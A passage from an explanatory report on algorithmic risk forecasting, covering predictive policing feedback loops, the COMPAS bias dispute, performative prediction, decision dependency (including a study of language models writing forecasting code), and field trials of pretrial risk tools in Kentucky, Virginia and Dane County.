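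Researchers would also need a way to deal with selective labels, the problem that outcomes are known only for people who were released. The New York study could do this because cases were randomly assigned to lenient and strict judges. Where possible, researchers would count violence from victims' reports or hospital records as well as arrests, because arrests partly reflect where the police look. Heavy policing can also make any tool less accurate for the people who live under it.

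If a model passed this test, the objection that forecasts of rare violence are too inaccurate to act on would no longer hold, at least for that use. If several independent teams with rich data and the best available models all fell well short, and were wrong about the same people, that would be strong evidence that accuracy is limited by what anyone can record about a person beforehand. The existing evidence points toward the second result, but it comes mostly from older models and limited data about each person.

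A drawback of the test is that researchers would need to collect private messages and other personal records from thousands of people who have not been convicted. Pollanen opposes gathering more records on individuals, and worries that showing how little officials can learn from current files will encourage them to do it.

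## How past decisions distort the records and the next forecast

Collecting more records will improve forecasts only if the records show what people did, and many also reflect where the authorities were looking. New York police made 1,851 arrests for possessing marijuana in public in 1994 and 39,212 in 2003. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) reviews research that attributes the rise to a shift in police attention from transit stations and tourist areas to public housing in Brooklyn and Queens. The housing police went from no such arrests to 3,769 a year. Someone who smoked marijuana outside a housing project in 2003 was therefore much more likely to get a criminal record than someone who did the same in 1994, and a risk tool that counts past offenses would give them a higher score because of that record.

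Records of crimes that residents report depend less on patrols, but they have gaps too. Isaac cites a study of a national victim survey from 1973 to 2005, which found that victims reported only 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes to the police. Non-white victims reported less often than white ones. Reporting also depends on trust in the police. By one estimate, minority neighborhoods in Milwaukee made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after officers there beat a man named Frank Jude.

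### Predictive policing and feedback loops

In a feedback loop, acting on a forecast produces records used to make the next forecast. The best-studied example is software that forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. It forecasts places rather than people, but patrols lead to arrests, and courts later use arrest records to forecast what individuals will do.

PredPol, a widely sold product of this kind, treats crimes like earthquakes, which tend to set off aftershocks nearby. It divides a city into small boxes and estimates the rate of crime in each one at time t as

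λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's usual rate, and the sum adds a temporary increase for each earlier crime in the box, which happened at time tᵢ. The size of the increase depends on θ, and ω sets how fast it fades. The only inputs are the type, place and time of past crimes. According to The Markup (2021), the company said leaving out race "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" of the sort other systems had caused.

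In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac, of the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drugs because a national health survey measures drug use independently of police records. Combining the survey with census data, they estimated that drug users lived all over the city. But Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016) reports that West Oakland and the area near International Boulevard had about 200 times more recorded drug arrests than other areas. Lum explains in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* that the algorithm would have sent patrols almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighborhoods. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

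Lum and Isaac then ran a version with feedback, in which patrols had a 20% chance each day of discovering additional crimes in the boxes the algorithm had picked. Those discoveries went back into the data, and the algorithm's estimates for the same boxes rose even further above its estimates for the rest of the city.

One weakness of the study is that it was a simulation and didn't use forecasts that PredPol had actually supplied to a police force. Another is that people don't always take drugs where they live. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, and that most drug use takes place indoors, often at home. PredPol said that it didn't forecast drug crime, but Isaac cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which the company's lobbyist offered San Francisco's police drug-crime forecasts. Doubts about where people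 take drugs weaken the comparison with police records, but they don't affect the result about feedback, because any box that gets extra patrols will tend to produce extra records.

### Two districts and one officer

Suppose one officer covers two districts, North and South. Every morning the officer picks a district at random, with odds proportional to the number of crimes on file for each. A visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in North and 11% of the time in South, and every crime uncovered goes on file. South has about 52% of the crime, so a fair rule would send the officer there on about 52% of days. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, prove that the officer will eventually go only to South.

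South has slightly more crime, so its file grows faster. The longer file brings more patrols, which uncover more crime, so the small difference in crime rates compounds. Feedback is a problem even if the districts have identical crime rates. The long-run split of patrols is then random, with odds that depend on the starting files. A district that began with twice as many crimes on file as the other would, on average, get two thirds of the patrols permanently.

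Patrols can take a very long time to shift toward South. If both districts start with ten crimes on file, a rough calculation that ignores chance puts South's share of patrols at 54% after 1,000 days and 60% only after about 13,000. Real systems can shift patrols faster because they give old crimes less weight. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with Lum and Isaac's data for the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime, giving each record a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. One area had 57% of the pair's estimated drug use, but its share of patrols rose to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

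Crimes that residents report bring the forecast closer to the truth, because police learn of them wherever officers are patrolling. The table shows where patrols end up in the long run. The third row uses Ensign and colleagues' formula, on the assumption that residents report crime in proportion to how much occurs.

| Crimes in the data | Patrols sent to South | Patrols sent to Oakland's busier area |
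|---|---|---|
| Fair share, for comparison | 52% | 57% |
| Only those that officers discover | 100% | 100% |
| Half discovered, half reported by residents | 54% | 60% |
| Only those that officers discover, with a correction | 52% | 57% |

With honest and even reporting, then, the distortion is small. The victim surveys suggest that reporting is not so even.

A police department can correct for uneven patrols by discarding a larger share of the records from places that officers visit more. Suppose North and South have the same crime rate, and officers have a 10% chance of discovering a crime on any day in either district. If they spend 900 days in North and 100 in South, they will discover about 90 crimes in North and 10 in South. If the department then randomly discards 90% of the North records and 10% of the South records, about nine will remain for each district, which correctly reflects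 their equal crime rates. Giving less weight to records from heavily patrolled places has the same effect.

Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's inputs in this way, without changing the software, and its forecasts then fluctuated around the true ratio. But the department in the example discards 82 of its 100 records. The method also doesn't correct for officers who overlook some people's offenses within a district, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if recorded crime doesn't track actual crime.

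There is less evidence from real policing. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomized trial in Los Angeles that compared days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts chose them. The trial found no significant difference in arrests by race between the two. But it didn't examine long-term use, and analysts who work from the same records could create the same feedback loop.

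In Semsar and colleagues' simulation of Baltimore, feedback skewed both predictive policing and traditional hot spots policing, in which police patrol the areas with the most recorded crime. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than the traditional method, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some versions of the simulation, the bias led to too many patrols in White neighborhoods. These results suggest that feedback loops don't require AI and that it is hard to know in advance which group they will harm.

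A feedback loop can also form around one person. Chicago's police used an algorithm to list people at risk of involvement in violence. According to Oakland North, it listed Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record. He found out when an officer came unannounced to warn him. Anything an officer notices on such a visit can go into the records used to calculate the person's next score.

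### The COMPAS dispute

Individual risk tools use the same records, which is one reason the dispute over racial bias in COMPAS has been hard to settle. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared defendants' scores with their arrests over the next two years, counting any score above "low" as a flag. The table shows the results for 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County.

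| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those not rearrested (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those rearrested (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those flagged (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the false positive rates that COMPAS was biased. Northpointe, the vendor, replied that a flag meant almost the same thing for both groups, since about 60% of flagged people were rearrested whatever their race. Both were right about the numbers. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that when two groups have different base rates of rearrest, an imperfect tool whose flags are correct equally often for both must have unequal error rates.

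The proof is short. Let p be the base rate and FNR the false negative rate, the share of people who do the thing but go unflagged. The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people who won't do the thing, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

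Suppose that 60% of the people a tool flags are rearrested, and that it misses 40% of those who are rearrested. These rates hold for two groups of 1,000 people, one with a 50% rearrest rate and the other with a 40% rate. In the first group, the tool correctly flags 300 of the 500 people who will be rearrested and wrongly flags 200 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second, it correctly flags 240 of 400 and wrongly flags 160 of 600, a false positive rate of 27%. The tool meets Northpointe's standard, but ProPublica would still find a large disparity. A court could raise the threshold for the first group until the false positive rates matched, but flagged people in the two groups would then be rearrested at different rates, and the tool would miss more of the people in the first group who will be rearrested.

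Which error rate should be equal across groups depends on what the flag leads to. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives flagged people a longer sentence than everyone else. If the difference is 12 months, ProPublica's figures imply that, among defendants who would not be rearrested, Black defendants would serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants (12 × 0.214). The false positive rate, which ProPublica compared, is therefore important for control decisions. The false negative rate matters more for offers of help, where the harm comes from failing to flag someone.

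ProPublica also made a mistake in preparing its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the mistake raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affected the positive predictive values, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates central to ProPublica's case.

Both sides in the dispute measured reoffending by arrests. Suppose police catch 90% of reoffenders in a heavily policed neighborhood and 75% in another, and 60 of every 100 flagged people are rearrested in each. Then about 67 of every 100 flagged people in the heavily policed neighborhood reoffended, compared with 80 in the other. A flag would be less reliable in the heavily policed neighborhood, but the arrest records would show it as equally reliable in both.

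### The surveillance ceiling

People in heavily policed places also collect more of the entries that points-based tools count, such as arrests and missed hearings, even if they will never be violent, so the tools wrongly flag more of them. Pollanen proves that this lowers the highest PPV such a tool can reach for people in these places, and calls this limit the surveillance ceiling.

In Pollanen's example, 3% of the people in each of two groups will be violent, and a tool checks their files for ten kinds of entry. Among people who won't be violent, each kind appears in 15% of files in the lightly policed group and 35% in the heavily policed group.

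| | Lightly policed group | Heavily policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among people who will be violent | 62% | 62% |
| Flagged, among everyone else | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 57 | 4 |
| Flags that are right | 64% | 11% |

Entries are a little over twice as common in the heavily policed group, but wrong flags are 13 times as common, because a tool that requires many entries before it flags someone magnifies any difference in how common each entry is. The gap grows as the tool counts more kinds of entry.

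The figures illustrate how the effect works, not how large it is in practice. No current tool comes close to a likelihood ratio of 57. Pollanen also assumes that people who will be violent have equally long files in both groups. If their files are somewhat longer where policing is heavy, the gap in PPV shrinks from about sixfold to fivefold. In the Broward County data, which Pollanen compared with the theory, Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants and a false positive rate for violence 2.9 times as high (14.2% against 4.9%). That fits the theory, but the same pattern would appear if Black defendants had longer records for some reason other than policing.

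### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy reliably, because people would react to any forecast that carried authority. Researchers in machine learning now use the term performative prediction for a forecast whose use changes the outcome it forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues gave it a formal definition in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Write θ for a model, D(θ) for the data that result once somebody uses that model, and Risk(θ, D) for the model's average error on data D. The error that matters after deployment is then

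PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model is performatively stable if, on the data that its use produces, no other model would have a lower error. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk (PR) of any model, where PR is a model's error on the data that its own use produces. In ordinary machine learning the data don't depend on the model, so a stable model is also optimal.

The two can differ when the data respond to the model. Suppose a probation office forecasts what share of a group will break the rules. Under ordinary supervision, officers catch 20%. When the forecast is higher they check more often, and each extra ten points of forecast risk leads them to catch another five people in every hundred, so that

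share caught = 20% + 0.5 × forecast

If the office forecasts 20%, officers will catch 30%. If it then raises the forecast to 30%, they will catch 35%. Further updates will bring the forecast to 40%, where officers catch exactly 40%. The forecast is then perfectly calibrated, and new data give the office no reason to change it, even though officers recorded half of the violations only because of the extra checks.

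The stable forecast of 40% has an average squared error of 0.24. A forecast that nobody will break the rules would have a lower error, 0.20, even though officers would still catch 20% of people, because ordinary supervision makes the records more uniform. A forecaster can therefore reduce its errors by making people more predictable as well as by understanding them better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, call the first steering and the second learning.

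Repeated updating settles on a stable model under certain conditions. The average error must curve upward by at least γ as the model moves away from its best setting, and β limits how much changes in the data can alter the slope of the error. If ε measures how strongly the data respond to changes in the model, updating converges when

ε < γ/β

In the probation example, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5, so each update halves the forecast's distance from 40%. If officers caught more than one extra person for every extra point of forecast risk, the forecast would keep rising until it reached 100%. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the conditions fails.

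The probation forecast is self-fulfilling, because acting on it helps make it come true. A forecast can also be self-defeating, as when a court reminds people who are likely to miss a hearing and they turn up. Zezulka and Genin observe in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* that officials should usually want high-risk forecasts to be self-defeating, since the purpose is to prevent the harm. They also argue that self-fulfilling forecasts of high risk are harder to detect. If people whom a model rated safe come to harm, somebody is likely to notice. But if an employment office withholds its best training from people who are likely to stay unemployed, and they do, the forecast looks accurate. Swiss data suggest that the risk is real, because jobseekers at high risk of staying unemployed were less likely to get the most effective programs, although they stood to gain the most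 from them.

### Decision dependency

Past decisions can also make high-risk people look safe. A study in Pittsburgh found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had kept such patients alive. This effect of past decisions on the recorded outcomes a model learns from is called decision dependency.

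Child protection hotlines face the same problem. To decide which reports to investigate, workers need to know how likely a child is to be harmed if nobody investigates. Models like the Allegheny tool forecast new reports about a family as a stand-in for harm. Suppose a hotline has records of 200 families, and investigators' help works well for those in serious trouble.

| | Investigated | Reported again | Not investigated | Reported again | Reported again overall |
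|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 families in serious trouble | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 10 (50%) | 18% |
| 100 families in less trouble | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 20 (25%) | 24% |

A model that learns from all the records will rate families in serious trouble as safer than other families, with a risk of 18% against 24%. Without an investigation, their risk is 50%, against 25% for the others. The model would be accurate about the records but would direct investigators away from the families they help most.

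Many analysts now ask language models to write this kind of code. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether the models notice the problem. The study covered 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six tested in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. Each request described a dataset and asked for code to forecast an outcome. The child welfare task was like the example above. The healthcare task was to forecast patients' costs so that a care program could choose whom to enroll. The employment task was to forecast jobseekers' earnings so that a training program could go to those who would earn least without it. The researchers varied how much guidance they gave and collected 9,240 responses. The table shows how often the code correctly estimated what would happen without the intervention.

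| | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six earlier models, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Five newer models, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Earlier models, told how decisions affect outcomes | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Newer models, told how decisions affect outcomes | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Earlier models, full instructions | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Newer models, full instructions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

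Full instructions specified what to estimate, the required assumption and the procedure, but the newer models needed only a plain description of the setting. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on employment because the data come from a famous job-training experiment that statisticians have used for decades to study this problem. If so, the 78% may overstate how well the models would do with an unfamiliar dataset from an employer.

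Newer models often described the problem without fixing it. They did this in 57% of their child welfare responses when given no guidance, and most of those responses warned that the code did not estimate what the risk would be without an investigation. An analyst who read the warning could correct the code, but analysts tend to accept what AI agents suggest. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their agent had been randomly assigned to favor.

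Zhang and Coston used synthetic or altered data, and an AI judge scored the code without running it. In one check, the judge agreed with a human author on 104 of 105 responses, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain the results.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy for decision dependency is to train the model only on untreated cases, the people for whom nobody intervened. In the hotline example, this gives the correct risks of 50% and 25%. But it leaves less data, with only 20 of the 100 families in serious trouble, and it relies on the strong assumption that, among families with the same recorded facts, the choice of whom to investigate had nothing to do with their risk. If workers investigated the families whose callers sounded most frightened, the remaining families would be safer, and the model would underestimate the danger. If workers investigated every family of a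 certain kind, there would be no untreated cases of that kind to learn from. When Zhang and Coston told models to use this method, only 2% of the correct responses from earlier models and 21% of those from newer models mentioned any assumption behind it.

Designers of pretrial tools already do this when they train on released defendants, so it doesn't solve the problem of selective labels.

Random audits avoid the assumption because the agency picks some cases by lottery and treats them the same way whatever the forecast. If the officer covering North and South chose a district by coin toss one day in ten, and the model used only records from those days, the records would show crime rates of about 10% and 11% however the other patrols were divided. The drawback is that the agency searches or investigates people whom nobody suspects, and must do so thousands of times when the conduct is rare.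 Reliably distinguishing a 3% rate from a 4% rate, for example, takes about 5,300 audits in each group.

Learning what happens without an intervention is even harder, because the agency has to withhold the intervention at random. Few people would let a hotline ignore serious reports at random, so in practice the agency could do this only with borderline reports.

Agencies can also measure outcomes independently of their own decisions, as Lum and Isaac did with the health survey. Surveys are expensive, and anonymous ones give only rates for areas or groups, so they can show that a model's forecasts are too high for a neighborhood but not which residents' forecasts are wrong. Hospital records could show that if an agency linked them to names, but the agency would then hold private medical information about the people it controls.

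Victims' reports are cheaper to collect, but they are also biased. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá in which two forecasting models used only crimes that victims had reported. Both predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police, whatever the actual level of crime.

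## Whether forecasts have improved decisions in practice

A forecast built on distorted records could still be worth having if officials decide better with it than without it. Whether it improves their decisions is a separate question from whether it predicts well, or predicts better than people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare the three questions to the stages of drug testing, which check first that a drug is safe, then how it compares with a placebo or the usual treatment, and finally whether patients get better. A risk tool can do well in the first two stages and still achieve nothing, because judges may ignore it or their decisions may have little effect on what defendants do.

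The review concludes that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In one laboratory experiment, people who saw an algorithm's advice changed their forecasts in only 7% of cases. The most favorable evidence is a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 field studies, which found less incarceration where officials used risk tools, with an odds ratio of 0.63. At that ratio, if 40 of every 100 people would be incarcerated without the tools, about 30 would be with them. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and studies of this kind often only compare a place before and after it adopted a tool.

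Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* reports that the North Carolina county used money bail less after it adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2014, with no increase in missed hearings or new crime. Such before-and-after comparisons can mislead. The county also trained its judges and changed other policies, so the PSA may not have caused these results. Arnold Ventures also has an interest in the findings because it funded the PSA's development.

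### Kentucky, Texas and Virginia

In 2011 Kentucky required risk assessment in bail decisions. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied the effects in more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and new crime rose along with releases, so there is little sign that judges became better at choosing whom to release.

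Some of the change in Kentucky probably came from the recommendations attached to the scores. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared cases in which bail judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the blame judges risk when they make a decision. A judge who releases someone on official advice may be blamed less if that person commits a crime.

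The effects disappeared even faster in Texas. Travis County introduced risk scores overnight, so *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) could compare defendants from just before and just after the change. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the reduction lasted no more than two months.

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative to incarceration, and who were nearly alike apart from the recommendation. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges therefore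 took the scores into account, although fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one.

Total incarceration didn't change, but judges gave less of it to people with low scores and more to people with high scores. If the scores had helped judges identify who was more dangerous, the same amount of incarceration should have prevented more crime, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

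One likely reason is that judges had goals besides reducing crime. Young people reoffend more, so they got high scores, but judges often treated youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with the 15 points expected if judges had followed every recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac expect the same reluctance to jail young people at bail hearings. This weakens the case for the simulated gains in bail, some of which may come from treating deliberate leniency as an error in judging risk.

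Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence for another explanation, that prison makes people more likely to reoffend. In Virginia, incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years. However, the scores were weak predictors, and even an instrument that Stevenson and Doleac built under ideal conditions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. The published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), estimates that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

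Virginia also scored sex offenders, and the rules allowed judges to use those scores only to justify longer sentences. Sentences for sex offenders still fell on average, possibly because low scores gave judges political cover to be lenient, much as a recommendation may have done in Kentucky.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomized field trial of how a risk tool, the PSA, affects judicial decisions. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner (the court official at a defendant's first hearing) saw the PSA and a recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases. The commissioner could require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment up front. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes interim data on 1,891 cases. The table shows how often decisions matched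 the recommendation, including in cases where the commissioner never saw it.

| | Commissioner didn't see the recommendation | Commissioner saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Recommendation was cash bail, decision was signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Recommendation was signature bond, decision was cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All decisions for cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

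As in Virginia, the tool changed who was treated more harshly but not how many people were. Random assignment makes it possible to test whether the choices improved despite selective labels, because the share of people who would offend on a signature bond, p, should be the same in both groups.

Let C be the share of people given cash bail and M the share who were released on a signature bond and then offended. Both are on record. Of the people given cash bail, p − M would have offended, so C − (p − M) got it unnecessarily. Adding the missed offenders gives the share of wrong decisions:

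wrong decisions = C + 2M − p

Subtracting one group's figure from the other's removes p, which nobody can observe, so

change in wrong decisions = change in C + 2 × (change in M)

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the share of wrong decisions, whether they counted missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes. This finding assumes that the tool affects defendants only through the commissioner's decision.

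The final results, reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), were similar. The PSA moved some decisions toward its recommendations. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score and 58% when the commissioner didn't. But 28% of all defendants whose commissioner saw the score committed new crimes, compared with 27% of the others. Missed hearings, violence, days in jail and racial disparities didn't change significantly either.

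Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA didn't separate high-risk people from low-risk people well in Dane County, where the rate of missed hearings rose only modestly with the score. The other is that bail made little difference to how defendants behaved. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on a stricter condition such as low cash bail, and that the other 95% would behave the same whatever the commissioner decided.

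Given these figures, even a much better tool might have shown no effect. If the score changes the decision in 6 of every 100 cases and one in 20 of those people responds to bail, only about 3 outcomes in every 1,000 cases could change.

### When judges override the score

A judge overrides a tool by deciding against its recommendation. Overrides are the main safeguard courts offer against bad forecasts, and also a common explanation for why good forecasts don't help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested both ideas in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared the rate of pretrial misconduct (missed hearings and new arrests) among each judge's defendants with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so that judges would not look worse simply for being more lenient than the algorithm.

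Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random overrides would have. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, but they were only about six of the 62 in the sample, so any explanation of their success is tentative.

The better judges used the facts in the file much as the others did, but differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher toward low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for serious violence while on release. In Virginia, too, judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring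 white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

The algorithm beat most judges in this city, while the PSA's recommendations did worse than the commissioners in Dane County, probably because the tools and judges differed and the two studies measured different things. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while commissioners working alone imposed it in 25%. A harsher rule will produce more unnecessary cash bail even if it ranks people equally well. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference in harshness by holding the release rate fixed.

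The Dane County result also depends on how one weighs mistakes. For violence, Ben-Michael and colleagues find the commissioner's decisions better than the PSA's if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 35% as bad as a missed violent offender. They also tested a large language model in the commissioner's place, and it did worse too, although language models have improved a lot since 2024.

Requiring judges to follow the score would remove the good overrides along with the bad ones, and pressure on judges hasn't helped so far. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterward, while misconduct rates hardly changed. A court could instead record each override and its outcome, then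 give more discretion to judges whose overrides turn out well. This would require many cases for each judge and, again, a way around selective labels.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's police tried forecasting without a clear decision that the forecasts were meant to improve. The National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, backed the project and the RAND Corporation evaluated it, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026). The first version of the Strategic Subject List, in 2013, named 426 people thought to be at the highest risk of gun violence. It scored them by their links to homicide victims, through people arrested with them and those people's associates. Later versions scored nearly 400,000 people from 0 to 500, based on factors such as their age at the latest arrest, their arrests for violence and the number of times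 they had been shot.

The department sent the names to district commanders but gave them little guidance on what to do. Some people got a visit like Robert McDaniel's, in which officers warned them that the police were watching and sometimes offered social services.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared the 426 people on the list with similar people who weren't on it. The program was meant partly to protect people, but those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, and the city's homicide trend didn't change. They were, however, nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suspected that officers had used the list to find suspects when trying to close cases. The two groups may also have differed in ways that police records didn't capture, so some of the extra arrests could reflect more shootings by people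 on the list.

Only three of Chicago's 405 homicide victims in the year after the list came out were on it. That is 0.7% of the 426 people listed, nearly 50 times the citywide rate, so the forecast did contain information. But the other 423 people weren't killed, and the list missed more than 99% of the victims. A commander with an effective way to protect people could still have used the list, but without one, its practical use was to watch the people on it.

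The department stopped using the scores in November 2019. Two months later, the city's inspector general published an advisory listing problems that included unreliable scores, poorly trained officers and weak controls on who could see the data. The scores had also counted arrests that never led to a conviction.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Some of these problems don't arise when forecasts are meant to help people, because students have less reason to fear an offer of tutoring than a visit from the police. Since 2012, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System has estimated how likely middle school students across the state are to graduate from high school on time. Schools see whether each student is labeled low, moderate or high risk and decide how to respond.

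In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Juan Perdomo and colleagues evaluated nearly a decade of data from the state's dropout prediction system. The system ranked students accurately by their risk of dropping out. To estimate its effect, the researchers compared students just above and below the cutoff for a high-risk label. The label may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they couldn't rule out that it had no effect. The Markup reported the same year that nearly three quarters of the students predicted not to graduate on time did graduate on time. Even a good ranking produces many false alarms when most students graduate.

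Perdomo and colleagues also found that information about students' schools and districts was enough to direct help as efficiently as individual scores, because dropping out was concentrated in particular places. Suppose two schools have 100 students each, and 30 students at the first and 5 at the second won't graduate. If the state can pay to tutor 100 students, tutoring everyone at the first school reaches 30 of the 35 who need it, and a perfect forecast would reach only five more. A perfect forecast would have a much larger advantage if the state could pay for only 35 places, but no real system is close to perfect. Helping a whole school also means that nobody has to label a child as a likely dropout.

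This result probably wouldn't carry over to control decisions, even where crime is just as concentrated. Offering tutoring to everyone at a school is only a small burden on students who don't need it, but detaining or searching everyone in a neighborhood would harm thousands of innocent people. The finding therefore weakens the case for individual forecasts most in decisions about offering help, where such forecasts are least objectionable.

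### What a decisive trial would look like

Dane County was unusually willing to test its tool, but its trial had weaknesses that a new one could avoid. If the same commissioners handle cases with and without the score, they may apply what they learn from it to all their cases, which would make the two groups look more alike. Randomly assigning whole courts instead of cases would prevent this. A new trial should also last several years, because the effects faded in Kentucky, Virginia and Texas, and it should end before anyone decides whether to adopt the tool. Dane County began supplying the PSA in every eligible case in January 2020, as *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) had announced, but the final results came four years later.

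Researchers also need to separate the value of the forecast from the value of the help. Suppose 40 courts want to reduce missed hearings. Ten get no caseworkers, and the other 30 get enough to help a tenth of their defendants. In ten of those 30, staff choose whom to help using their own judgment, in another ten they choose after seeing a forecast, and in the last ten they choose by lottery. Researchers then count missed hearings among all defendants, whether or not they got help.

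If the courts with forecasts do no better than those relying on staff judgment, the forecast adds nothing useful to what staff already know. If the lottery does as well as either, the money would be better spent on more caseworkers. If none of the 30 courts does better than the ten without caseworkers, the caseworkers' help doesn't work, and forecasting can't make it work. Employers could run the same kind of trial with offers meant to keep employees from resigning.

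Detention is harder to test because no court could jail people at random. Researchers could instead compare judges who work alone, judges who see a forecast, and judges who see a simple score based on age and past convictions. They would have to compare the groups at equal rates of detention, and they should record the jobs and homes that detained people lose.

Such a trial would also need enough cases to detect a realistic effect. If a tool could change only 3 outcomes in every 1,000 cases, as the Dane County figures suggest, researchers would need about 340,000 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most counties don't have that many cases, so a trial makes more sense for decisions already known to change what people do.

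## Employers' forecasts of resignation and misconduct

Managers can often persuade an employee to stay by offering better pay or more interesting work, so a forecast of resignation looks easier to act on than a forecast of crime. To help them keep staff, some large companies use flight-risk models, which estimate how likely each employee is to resign within a set period, often six months. The models use facts from personnel files, such as age, length of service, pay, time since the last promotion and length of commute. Managers or personnel staff then see a score for each person or a list of names. Outsiders can make these forecasts too. The American company hiQ Labs sold employers flight-risk scores based on public LinkedIn profiles, which led to a long legal fight with LinkedIn.

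### Accuracy on real staff

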